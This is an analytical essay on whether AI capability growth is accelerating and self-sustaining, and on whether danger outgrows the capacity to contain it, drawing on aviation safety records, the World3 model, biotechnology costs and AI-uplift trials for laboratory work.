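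METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50 percent success rate. In its *Time Horizon 1.1* update of January 2026, METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024, compared with about 196 days for models since 2019. In May the UK AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months using METR's stricter horizon, which requires an 80 percent success rate. In its latest measurements, METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but it considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks.

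The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number, much as an IQ test does. Epoch AI finds that the best score on this index has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. The latest record on its list is 162, set by Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. The table below gives ECI scores and METR time horizons for four models. The horizons are approximate because METR later lowered some recent ones by up to a fifth.

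| Model | ECI | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 142 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 150 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 155 | 12 hours |

The two columns rank the models identically and one converts into the other, although one looks like steady improvement and the other like an explosion. When Epoch AI launched the index, it found that 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon doubles 2.8 times a year, or once every 4.3 months, very close to the Security Institute's figure. A blog post, *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, finds the same relation in Anthropic's own version of the index, with an almost perfect fit.

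Progress can be measured on other scales too. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-curve in the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. Some economists who study AI treat the exponential of the index, e^ECI, as the measure of capability. The next table shows a hypothetical series of models that gains 14 points a year on the index, tested on a benchmark of difficulty 150.

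| Month | ECI | Benchmark score | Time horizon | e^ECI (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 136 | 6% | 30 minutes | 1 |
| 6 | 143 | 20% | 1.3 hours | 1,100 |
| 12 | 150 | 50% | 3.5 hours | 1.2 million |
| 18 | 157 | 80% | 9 hours | 1.3 billion |
| 24 | 164 | 94% | 24 hours | 1.4 trillion |

The same two years of progress can be described as a straight line, a nearly complete S-curve, or either of two exponentials, one of which doubles every 18 days.

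None of the columns is the single correct measure. Epoch AI says a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on its scale, but other things people care about need not be linear in it. The spacing between models depends on Epoch AI's assumption of an S-curve for every benchmark. A differently shaped curve would put most models in the same order but stretch some of the gaps. Time horizons at least have a natural unit, but a task that takes a person twice as long isn't necessarily twice as hard, or twice as dangerous to automate.

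The evidence that AI progress has sped up is somewhat stronger than the evidence for any particular curve. In Epoch AI's data, the index has risen 90 percent faster since April 2024, and growth in METR's horizon sped up by 40 percent that October. Epoch AI also fitted several curves, including straight lines and hyperbolas, to four measures of AI progress and checked how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently due to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. But a single step up to a faster line is very different from a hyperbola, which keeps speeding up. Many of the newer benchmarks test mathematics and coding, which reasoning models are best at, and this may exaggerate the step.

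Even a perfect forecast of the index would not be enough to determine the risk, which also depends on how the hazard changes with capability. Suppose that the index keeps rising by 14 points a year and that the hazard is now 0.01 percent a year. If the hazard doubles with every 5 points, as the time horizon does, the cumulative chance of catastrophe reaches 50 percent in just under five years. If each point instead adds 0.01 percentage points to the hazard, it takes 31 years. If further points add nothing, it takes about 6,900 years.

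### Whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration

A change of scale can't alter whether the feedback from AI to AI research is strong enough to keep accelerating progress by itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out the condition for this. In the paper, A stands for algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power to reach the same capability. Progress in A depends on A directly, through φ, and also through a loop in which better algorithms make more capable models and those models do better research. This is Kremer's loop with AI in place of people. With human labour and computing power held constant, acceleration sustains itself if φ plus the strength of the loop is greater than 1.

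To apply this, they rearrange the condition into a product of three numbers that must exceed 1:

- The return to research, or how fast efficiency grows relative to research effort. Both have been growing about threefold a year, so they set it to 1. (In Bloom and colleagues' data, the same ratio is about 5 for chips and 0.3 for the US economy.)
- The gain in research effort from a more capable model, which nobody has measured well.
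- The gain in capability from better algorithms. A 2.7-fold rise in efficiency adds about 6.5 points to the ECI.

With the first number at 1 and the last at 6.5, the middle number must be more than 1/6.5, so each extra ECI point would have to raise research productivity by about 15 percent. The same condition applies if we use time horizons instead, where every doubling of the horizon would have to multiply research productivity by about 2.2.

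The best available evidence falls short of that threshold. Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. AI tools had no clear effect on engineers' productivity at the time of the earlier release, but Anthropic's staff have since reported working about four times as fast with AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, compounded. Meeting the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues consider even the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate, and conclude that AI progress is not currently self-sustaining in this sense, though the feedback is getting stronger.

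I wouldn't put much weight on the gap between 9 and 15 percent, partly because 9 percent is an average over the whole period. If the first eight points did nothing for research and the last eight produced the entire fourfold gain, the recent figure would be about 19 percent a point, which is above the threshold. If the last eight points produced the entire gain but it was only twofold, the recent figure would be 9 percent.

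The return to research is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. The threshold rises to about 20 percent a point at 2.5-fold and drops to under 8 percent at tenfold, where the estimated 9 percent would be enough. But the tenfold figure fits badly with the rest of the calculation. Combined with training compute that grows four- to fivefold a year, it implies a rise in the index of about 24 points a year, while the actual rate is 14. Threefold progress implies 16 to 18. The threshold could also be higher, because the return to research is lower if research effort is growing faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

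In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended, rapid acceleration.

Crossing the threshold wouldn't guarantee hyperbolic growth either, because the loop can weaken. If AI learns to improve only some of the processes that training requires, the others become bottlenecks of the kind Thorstad describes. Some improvements also work only at large scale, so they stop yielding gains when the supply of chips stops growing. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", and think acceleration is more likely in narrow skills that are easy to check, such as writing faster code, than in everything the economy needs. Revenue could strengthen the loop, since more capable models earn money that buys more chips.

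*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that accelerating progress is an imperfect sign of self-amplification. Better baseline research can speed up progress without self-amplification, and a system can become self-amplifying before the acceleration shows in the data. If companies learn from each other's improvements, the whole industry can also become self-amplifying while no single company does. A calculation based on one company's engineers would miss this.

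### What would settle the question

Longer data series alone won't show which growth law technology follows. Progress has come with rapid growth in researchers, chips and spending, so a steady exponential could result from strong feedback or merely from steady growth in these inputs. Telling these apart requires cases where the inputs stop growing. If the percentage growth rate then falls, φ, with any feedback included, is below 1. If the rate stays constant, φ equals 1, and if it rises, φ is above 1.

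For AI, companies could answer much of the question now. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI labour, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. The most valuable experiment would randomly assign successive models to research teams and compare how much the teams get done, because this would directly measure the least certain of the three numbers. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. A shortage of electricity or capital that limited the supply of chips for a few years would be a tougher test, and it could happen unplanned.

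It will take longer to settle which growth law the economy as a whole follows. Better archaeological estimates of early populations could show whether growth accelerated smoothly or in a few jumps. The value of φ should become clearer if the number of human researchers levels off, but AI may be doing much of the research by then, and economists would have to measure its contribution to separate its effect from that of φ.

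## Whether danger outgrows the capacity to contain it

Even a well-established growth law for technology would not settle the argument about finite systems, because a system's capacity, the largest load it can bear at a given time, can grow too. A city can raise its levees as the river floods higher. Capacity is finite at every date but may never stop growing, and the system fails when the ratio of load to capacity passes 1.

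### Load against capacity

The table shows which side is ahead in the long run, whatever the margin at the start.

| | Capacity follows a power law in time | Capacity grows exponentially |
|---|---|---|
| **Load follows a power law in time** | The side with the larger exponent | Capacity |
| **Load grows exponentially** | Load | The side with the larger growth rate |

If danger and the capacity to contain it grow as power laws with the same exponent, or exponentially at the same rate, their ratio settles at a constant, and whether capacity stays ahead depends on the starting margin. Danger that grows hyperbolically would become infinite at a finite time, so it overtakes exponential or power-law capacity before then.

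A load that grows exponentially eventually overtakes a capacity that grows as a power law, but this can take a very long time. Suppose the load grows at 1 percent a year, while capacity starts ten times higher and grows as 10·(1 + 0.01t)⁴, which is 4 percent a year at first. The system gets safer every year for 300 years, until capacity is 127 times the load, and anyone judging by that record would expect it to stay safe. The margin then shrinks, returning to tenfold around year 935, and the load overtakes capacity around year 1,280.

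In the reverse case, a load that follows a power law in time always ends up below an exponentially growing capacity, but it may exceed that capacity first. For example, if the load is (1 + 0.1t)² and capacity is 10·e^(0.02t), the load exceeds capacity from about year 35 to year 179 and never again. A system that can't survive 144 years of overload would fail before capacity caught up.

When the danger is a small chance of catastrophe rather than a fixed limit, a falling ratio of load to capacity may not be enough. The hazard must fall fast enough for its sum over time to stay finite. If the hazard is proportional to this ratio, and load and capacity both follow power laws in time, capacity's exponent must exceed load's by more than 1.

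Load and capacity are rarely independent, though the analysis so far treats them as if they were. Aviation accidents have led people to increase capacity, while in the best-known model of a finite world, too much load destroys capacity.

### Fifty years of safer flying

Arnold Barnett, a management scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has tracked the risk of flying for decades. He measures it in passenger deaths per boarding, because that is a passenger's chance of dying on a flight. MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* (2024) gives his worldwide figures, which cover both accidents and deliberate attacks. The table combines them with approximate World Bank passenger counts for one year in each period. The last column divides the passenger count by boardings per death.

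| Period | Boardings per death | Passengers in a sample year | Expected deaths in that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 350,000 | 310 million (1970) | 890 |
| 1978–87 | 750,000 | 640 million (1980) | 860 |
| 1988–97 | 1.3 million | 1.02 billion (1990) | 790 |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million | 1.67 billion (2000) | 620 |
| 2008–17 | 7.9 million | 2.63 billion (2010) | 330 |
| 2018–22 | 13.7 million | 4.4 billion (2019) | 320 |

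Expected deaths fell by almost two thirds while traffic grew 14-fold. Traffic rose by between 5 and 6 percent a year and the risk per boarding fell by about 7 percent a year, both roughly exponentially. The capacity to contain danger therefore grew faster than the danger, by a couple of percentage points a year.

That is a narrow lead. Between 1970 and 1990, expected deaths fell by only 11 percent, and one more percentage point of traffic growth a year would have made them rise. They also hardly changed between 2010 and 2019. Single years are a poor guide because crashes are now so rare. Barnett (2018), in *Airline Safety*, told an audience that four billion passengers flew in 2017 and accidents killed seven, but warned them not to jump to conclusions. At the average risk for that decade, about 500 would have died in 2017.

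Barnett attributes the improvement in airline safety to better equipment such as collision avoidance systems, extensive training, and the work of regulators and accident investigators. He did not expect the risk to stop falling just because it was already low, and so far there is no sign that it has. In the late 1990s the US Federal Aviation Administration aimed to cut the fatality rate on American airlines by 80 percent. By 2007–15, according to Barnett (2015), the risk of death per boarding had fallen by 98 percent, to 1 in 127 million.

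But safety didn't improve by itself as the industry grew. *Airline Safety: The Last Decade* reports that in 1979–86, after the United States deregulated its airlines, the new jet carriers had twelve times the death risk per flight of the established ones, which cut the recent progress in domestic jet safety by nearly half. In 2018–22, passengers in the riskiest group of countries were still 36.5 times as likely to die per boarding as those in the safest group. Even so, an earlier MIT News article reports that flying in the higher-risk countries had become safer than it had been in the leading countries a few decades before.

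The series also leaves out deaths from disease spread on aircraft. Barnett and his co-author Jan Reig Torra estimate that Covid-19 infections on aircraft led to about 4,760 deaths worldwide between March 2020 and December 2022, many of them among people who had not flown. If about 16 billion passengers boarded in 2018–22, accidents and attacks killed roughly 1,200 people in those five years. Aviation had become extremely good at preventing deaths from accidents and attacks, but by these estimates the Covid-19 infections it spread killed about four times as many people.

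### Overshoot in *The Limits to Growth*

The best-known attempt to compare load with capacity for the whole world is *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which a team at MIT wrote for the Club of Rome, an international group of scientists, officials and business people. Their computer model, World3, tracks population, industry, food, pollution and resources from 1900 to 2100. In the model, population and industrial capital grow exponentially because each feeds its own growth. Pollution, resource depletion and famine counteract that growth, but only after a delay.

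The delay causes the overshoot. Suppose visible harm appears 20 years after the load of a pollutant passes the limit, and people stop increasing their emissions as soon as they see it. If the load grows by 3.5 percent a year, it will by then be twice the limit. If it grows in equal yearly steps and took a century to reach the limit, it will be only 20 percent over. The growth law therefore affects how far a system overshoots as well as when. Overshoot can also reduce the capacity itself, for instance when farmers exhaust the soil. If the limit has halved by the time the load is twice the original limit, people have to cut the load by three quarters.

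In the model's "standard run", the world starts with enough resources for 250 years at 1970 rates of use. By 1970 industry has used only about 5 percent of what existed in 1900, but continued growth soon depletes the rest. Mining poorer deposits takes more and more capital, until too little is left to replace worn-out factories. Industry collapses, causing agriculture to collapse too. Population keeps rising for a time because so many people are young, and then falls.

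In the model, doubling the resources still ends in collapse, this time because of rising pollution. Recycling that cuts the need for new resources to a quarter has much the same result. If people also cut pollution per unit of output to a quarter, the world runs out of farmland. Each of these improvements happens once, and a fourfold improvement offsets only two doublings of industrial output. The team found the same pattern for single minerals. Known chromium reserves would have lasted 420 years at the 1972 rate of use, but only 95 years if use grew by 2.6 percent a year. At that growth rate, five times the reserves would have lasted 154 years.

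The team did find stable futures, in which people improved technology and also stopped the growth of population and industrial capital. Timing mattered a great deal. In one pair of runs, people who waited from 1975 to 2000 to act used as many resources in those 25 years as people who started in 1975 used in 125.

World3 has no single variable for technology, because its developers thought that birth control pills and oil rigs affect the world too differently to combine in one. The economists Allen Kneese and Ronald Ridker told the US Congress in 1973 that the developers had biased their case by letting population, capital and pollution grow exponentially while technology improved only in steps, if at all.

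In *World Dynamics: A Note* (1972), Robert Boyd modified the predecessor of World3, which the engineer Jay Forrester had described in his 1971 book *World Dynamics*. Boyd added technology as a quantity that grows over time, raising food production and reducing pollution and the use of resources. With assumptions that a technological optimist would choose, the modelled world settled at a high standard of living instead of collapsing. Boyd concluded that the model could not resolve the dispute between optimists and pessimists, because its result depended on whose assumptions were used.

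The World3 team had argued that a model's feedback loops matter more than its exact numbers, and that even large changes in the data rarely prevent collapse in the model. Boyd's result is compatible with this because he added a feedback loop. In terms of the table above, he changed capacity from a quantity that people can raise a few times into one that keeps growing. Neither the team nor Boyd had measured which is right. Allen (1975), in *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World*, reviewed two modifications of the world model and found that its creators had generally overstated its value as a policy tool.

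Later comparisons with data are less conclusive than they sound. In 2008 the physicist Graham Turner found that thirty years of data matched the standard run well, but the collapse in that run comes after 2000, so he tested only the growth before it. In 2020 Gaya Herrington compared more recent data with four scenarios. The two that fitted best were one with doubled resources, which ends in collapse, and one with very rapid technological progress, which ends in a milder decline, but they had barely diverged by then. A 2023 study refitted World3 to data up to 2022 and again got overshoot and collapse, with most peaks higher and a few years later. This isn't independent evidence for a collapse, because the refitted model kept the original feedback loops. Brian Hayes worked through the model's 150 equations for *Computation and the Human Predicament* (American Scientist, 2012) and was no more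 confident in its predictions afterwards.

Nordhaus (1992) observed that opponents of growth had become less concerned about running out of resources than about excessive consumption. Whether technology keeps up depends on the kind of damage, so a single figure for the world's capacity to contain it would hide the differences. American emissions of sulphur dioxide have fallen by more than 90 percent since 1970, although the economy has grown several times larger. Over the same period, the world's yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels more than doubled. Filters on power stations reduced sulphur emissions fairly cheaply, but nothing as cheap exists for carbon dioxide.

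### Cheaper biology and who can use it

Biotechnology is harder to judge, because the feared catastrophe has never happened. Prices are easiest to measure. The US National Human Genome Research Institute put the cost of sequencing a human genome at about $95 million in 2001 and about $500 in 2022, so it halved roughly every 14 months. The cost of making DNA fell more slowly, from around $10 per letter of genetic code to less than 10 cents in about two decades, halving about every three years.

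Sequencing helps people detect and identify a new disease, while an attacker has more use for synthesis, so these figures seem to favour defenders. But cheap sequencing protects nobody until health services use it routinely, and many don't. The slowest step also limits how fast a defence can work. Scientists designed a Covid-19 vaccine within days of receiving the virus's genome in January 2020, but the first authorization of a fully tested vaccine in the West came eleven months later, after trials.

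Prices are also a poor guide to the number of capable people, as is Sotos's count of authors. AI might raise that number by giving beginners expert advice. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) consists of difficult practical questions about laboratory work. OpenAI's o3 model answered 44 percent correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22 percent on questions in their own specialities.

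But good advice does not guarantee success in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that stand in for the harder parts of working with viruses. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet-only group.

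These percentages are 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76. With so few completions, the trial can rule out only large effects. A rough 95 percent interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points in favour of the internet to 6 in favour of AI, so AI could have almost doubled the completion rate without the trial detecting it. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6 times.

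The models also date from mid-2025, and AI has improved quickly since. METR's time horizon for the best models roughly tripled between August 2025 and February 2026. The trial is good evidence that AI had not made this work easy for beginners by the summer of 2025. It gives little idea of what a newer model would do, or how much AI helps someone who already has laboratory training.

Most novices failed, which supports the view that practical skill is a strong barrier. But about 6 percent succeeded after a few weeks, which would be many people if a large group tried. Completing these tasks is still far from causing a pandemic, which would also require the right materials and a suitable pathogen.

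Some think that defence must stay behind offence, however many capable attackers there are. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* calls it a truism that defensive technology generally lags offensive technology. It also cites Cooper, who starts from a computer science theorem that no program can stop every possible piece of self-replicating software and infers that no medical treatment could stop every possible pathogen. Even if he is right, defenders don't need a perfect treatment. Clean indoor air or good protective masks could lower the hazard even for pathogens nobody has thought of yet. Sotos allows for this, since his number of dangerous entities reflects the balance between offence and defence, and better defences would lower it.

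### When the first accident is the last

Aviation had a long series of survivable failures to learn from, which a defence against extinction would lack. After an airliner and a small private plane collided over Cerritos, California, in 1986, Congress required airliners to carry collision avoidance equipment. The requirement came too late for the people on board, but it made flying safer for later passengers.

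Suppose a technology has 100 hidden flaws, each with a 1 percent chance per year of causing an accident. In the first year there is about one accident. If engineers find and fix the flaw behind every accident, about 37 flaws remain after a century and 5 after three centuries, and the accident rate falls in proportion. Now suppose the flaws and their probabilities are the same, but any accident would end civilization, leaving nobody to fix the remaining flaws. The chance of surviving the first year is 37 percent, and the chance of surviving five years is less than 1 percent.

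Sotos's model makes the same assumption, because it stops at the first use of a civilization-ending technology and ignores near misses. This is too pessimistic if smaller events share causes with the one that ends civilization. An engineered pandemic would spread through the same airports as a natural one, so lessons from Covid-19 about masks, vaccines and border controls would still be useful. Pilots and air traffic controllers likewise report near-collisions so that investigators can act before anybody dies. The American aviation record suggests this works, since the risk of flying kept falling after fatal crashes had become too rare for investigators to learn much from them.

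People learn less from small accidents when the terminal danger arises in a different way. Studying laboratory leaks helps a good deal with improving protective equipment but very little with stopping someone who wants to release a pathogen. A long run without disaster can even do harm if people take it as evidence that they can relax their precautions. People also have to act on what they learn, which is easier in aviation than in most fields. Investigators can usually recover the wreckage, airlines lose customers when their planes crash, and a regulator can ground a whole fleet, whereas no regulator has this power over rival armies.

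The aviation record shows that people can make a growing technology safer at an exponential rate for half a century, which is evidence against the view that danger must always outgrow control. It gives much less reason to expect similar progress against a catastrophe that has no smaller versions, or whose smaller versions people fail to study.

### How complexity can reduce capacity

So far, new technology has either added to capacity or left it unchanged, except during an overshoot. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, David Manheim (2020) suggests a worse possibility. He argues that as technology advances, societies come to depend on increasingly complex, interdependent systems, which may become so fragile that an ordinary shock could bring them down. He presents this as one form of Bostrom's vulnerable world, though it requires neither a dangerous invention, as Bostrom's main examples do,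 nor anyone who wants to cause harm.

The mechanism is partly economic. A spare warehouse or a second supplier costs money every year and helps only in a crisis, so a firm that does without them can undercut one that doesn't. Suppose a product depends on 100 suppliers, each with a 0.1 percent chance of failing in a given month. The chance that all of them deliver that month is 90 percent. With 1,000 equally reliable suppliers, it is 37 percent. To keep it at 90 percent, each supplier's chance of failing would have to fall to 0.01 percent.

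If each of the 1,000 suppliers has a backup that fails independently, the chance that the product arrives rises to 99.9 percent. Airliners are very complex but also very safe, because regulators insist on backups for their critical systems. Complexity therefore doesn't have to reduce capacity. The danger comes when complexity is combined with pressure to remove whatever looks unused, or when backups share a weakness, such as two suppliers that need the same port.

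Manheim's hypothesis is hard to test against history, because richer and more complex societies have generally coped better with bad harvests and storms than poorer ones. A defender can reply that frequent small shocks keep a society prepared only for small shocks. If so, its capacity to cope could appear to grow for a long time while the largest shock it could survive got smaller.

### What to measure

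For dangers that kill people every year, the most useful number is total harm. Deaths per boarding would have fallen even if traffic had grown fast enough for total deaths to rise. But the trend in total harm can also mislead. In the late-crossing example, the ratio of load to capacity improved for 300 years. The growth rates gave a much earlier warning, because capacity's growth slowed from 4 percent a year to 2 percent in the first century while load kept growing at 1 percent. Anyone tracking a danger should therefore record how fast each side grows and whether either is slowing down.

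Counting events is almost useless for estimating the risk of catastrophes that have never happened. If none has occurred in the 81 years since 1945, the record is compatible, at the usual 95 percent level, with any annual hazard from nearly zero to 3.7 percent. Researchers therefore have to measure the steps that come before a catastrophe.

In biotechnology, researchers could repeat the novice trial with each new generation of AI models, using the same tasks and adding people with some training. Each group would need about 320 people, four times as many as Hong and colleagues had, to give an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 percent. Parallel trials of defenders should test whether AI helps a public health laboratory identify an unfamiliar disease faster. Companies that sell DNA could also let independent testers place suspicious orders and publish the share that got through.

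Time is a useful unit for comparing danger with the capacity to contain it. An outbreak that doubles every week grows about a thousandfold in ten weeks. If health services took ten weeks to notice a new disease a decade ago and take five now, the outbreak is about 30 times smaller when they start to respond. The same approach works for pollution, by comparing the delay between damage and response with the doubling time of emissions.

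Fragility needs a different test, because an efficient system looks healthy until something breaks. Governments could record how many days of essential supplies a country holds and how many critical goods have only one source. They could also switch off part of a system in a planned exercise and time how long it takes to restore service. If recovery took longer with each exercise, capacity would be shrinking even in years when nothing went wrong.
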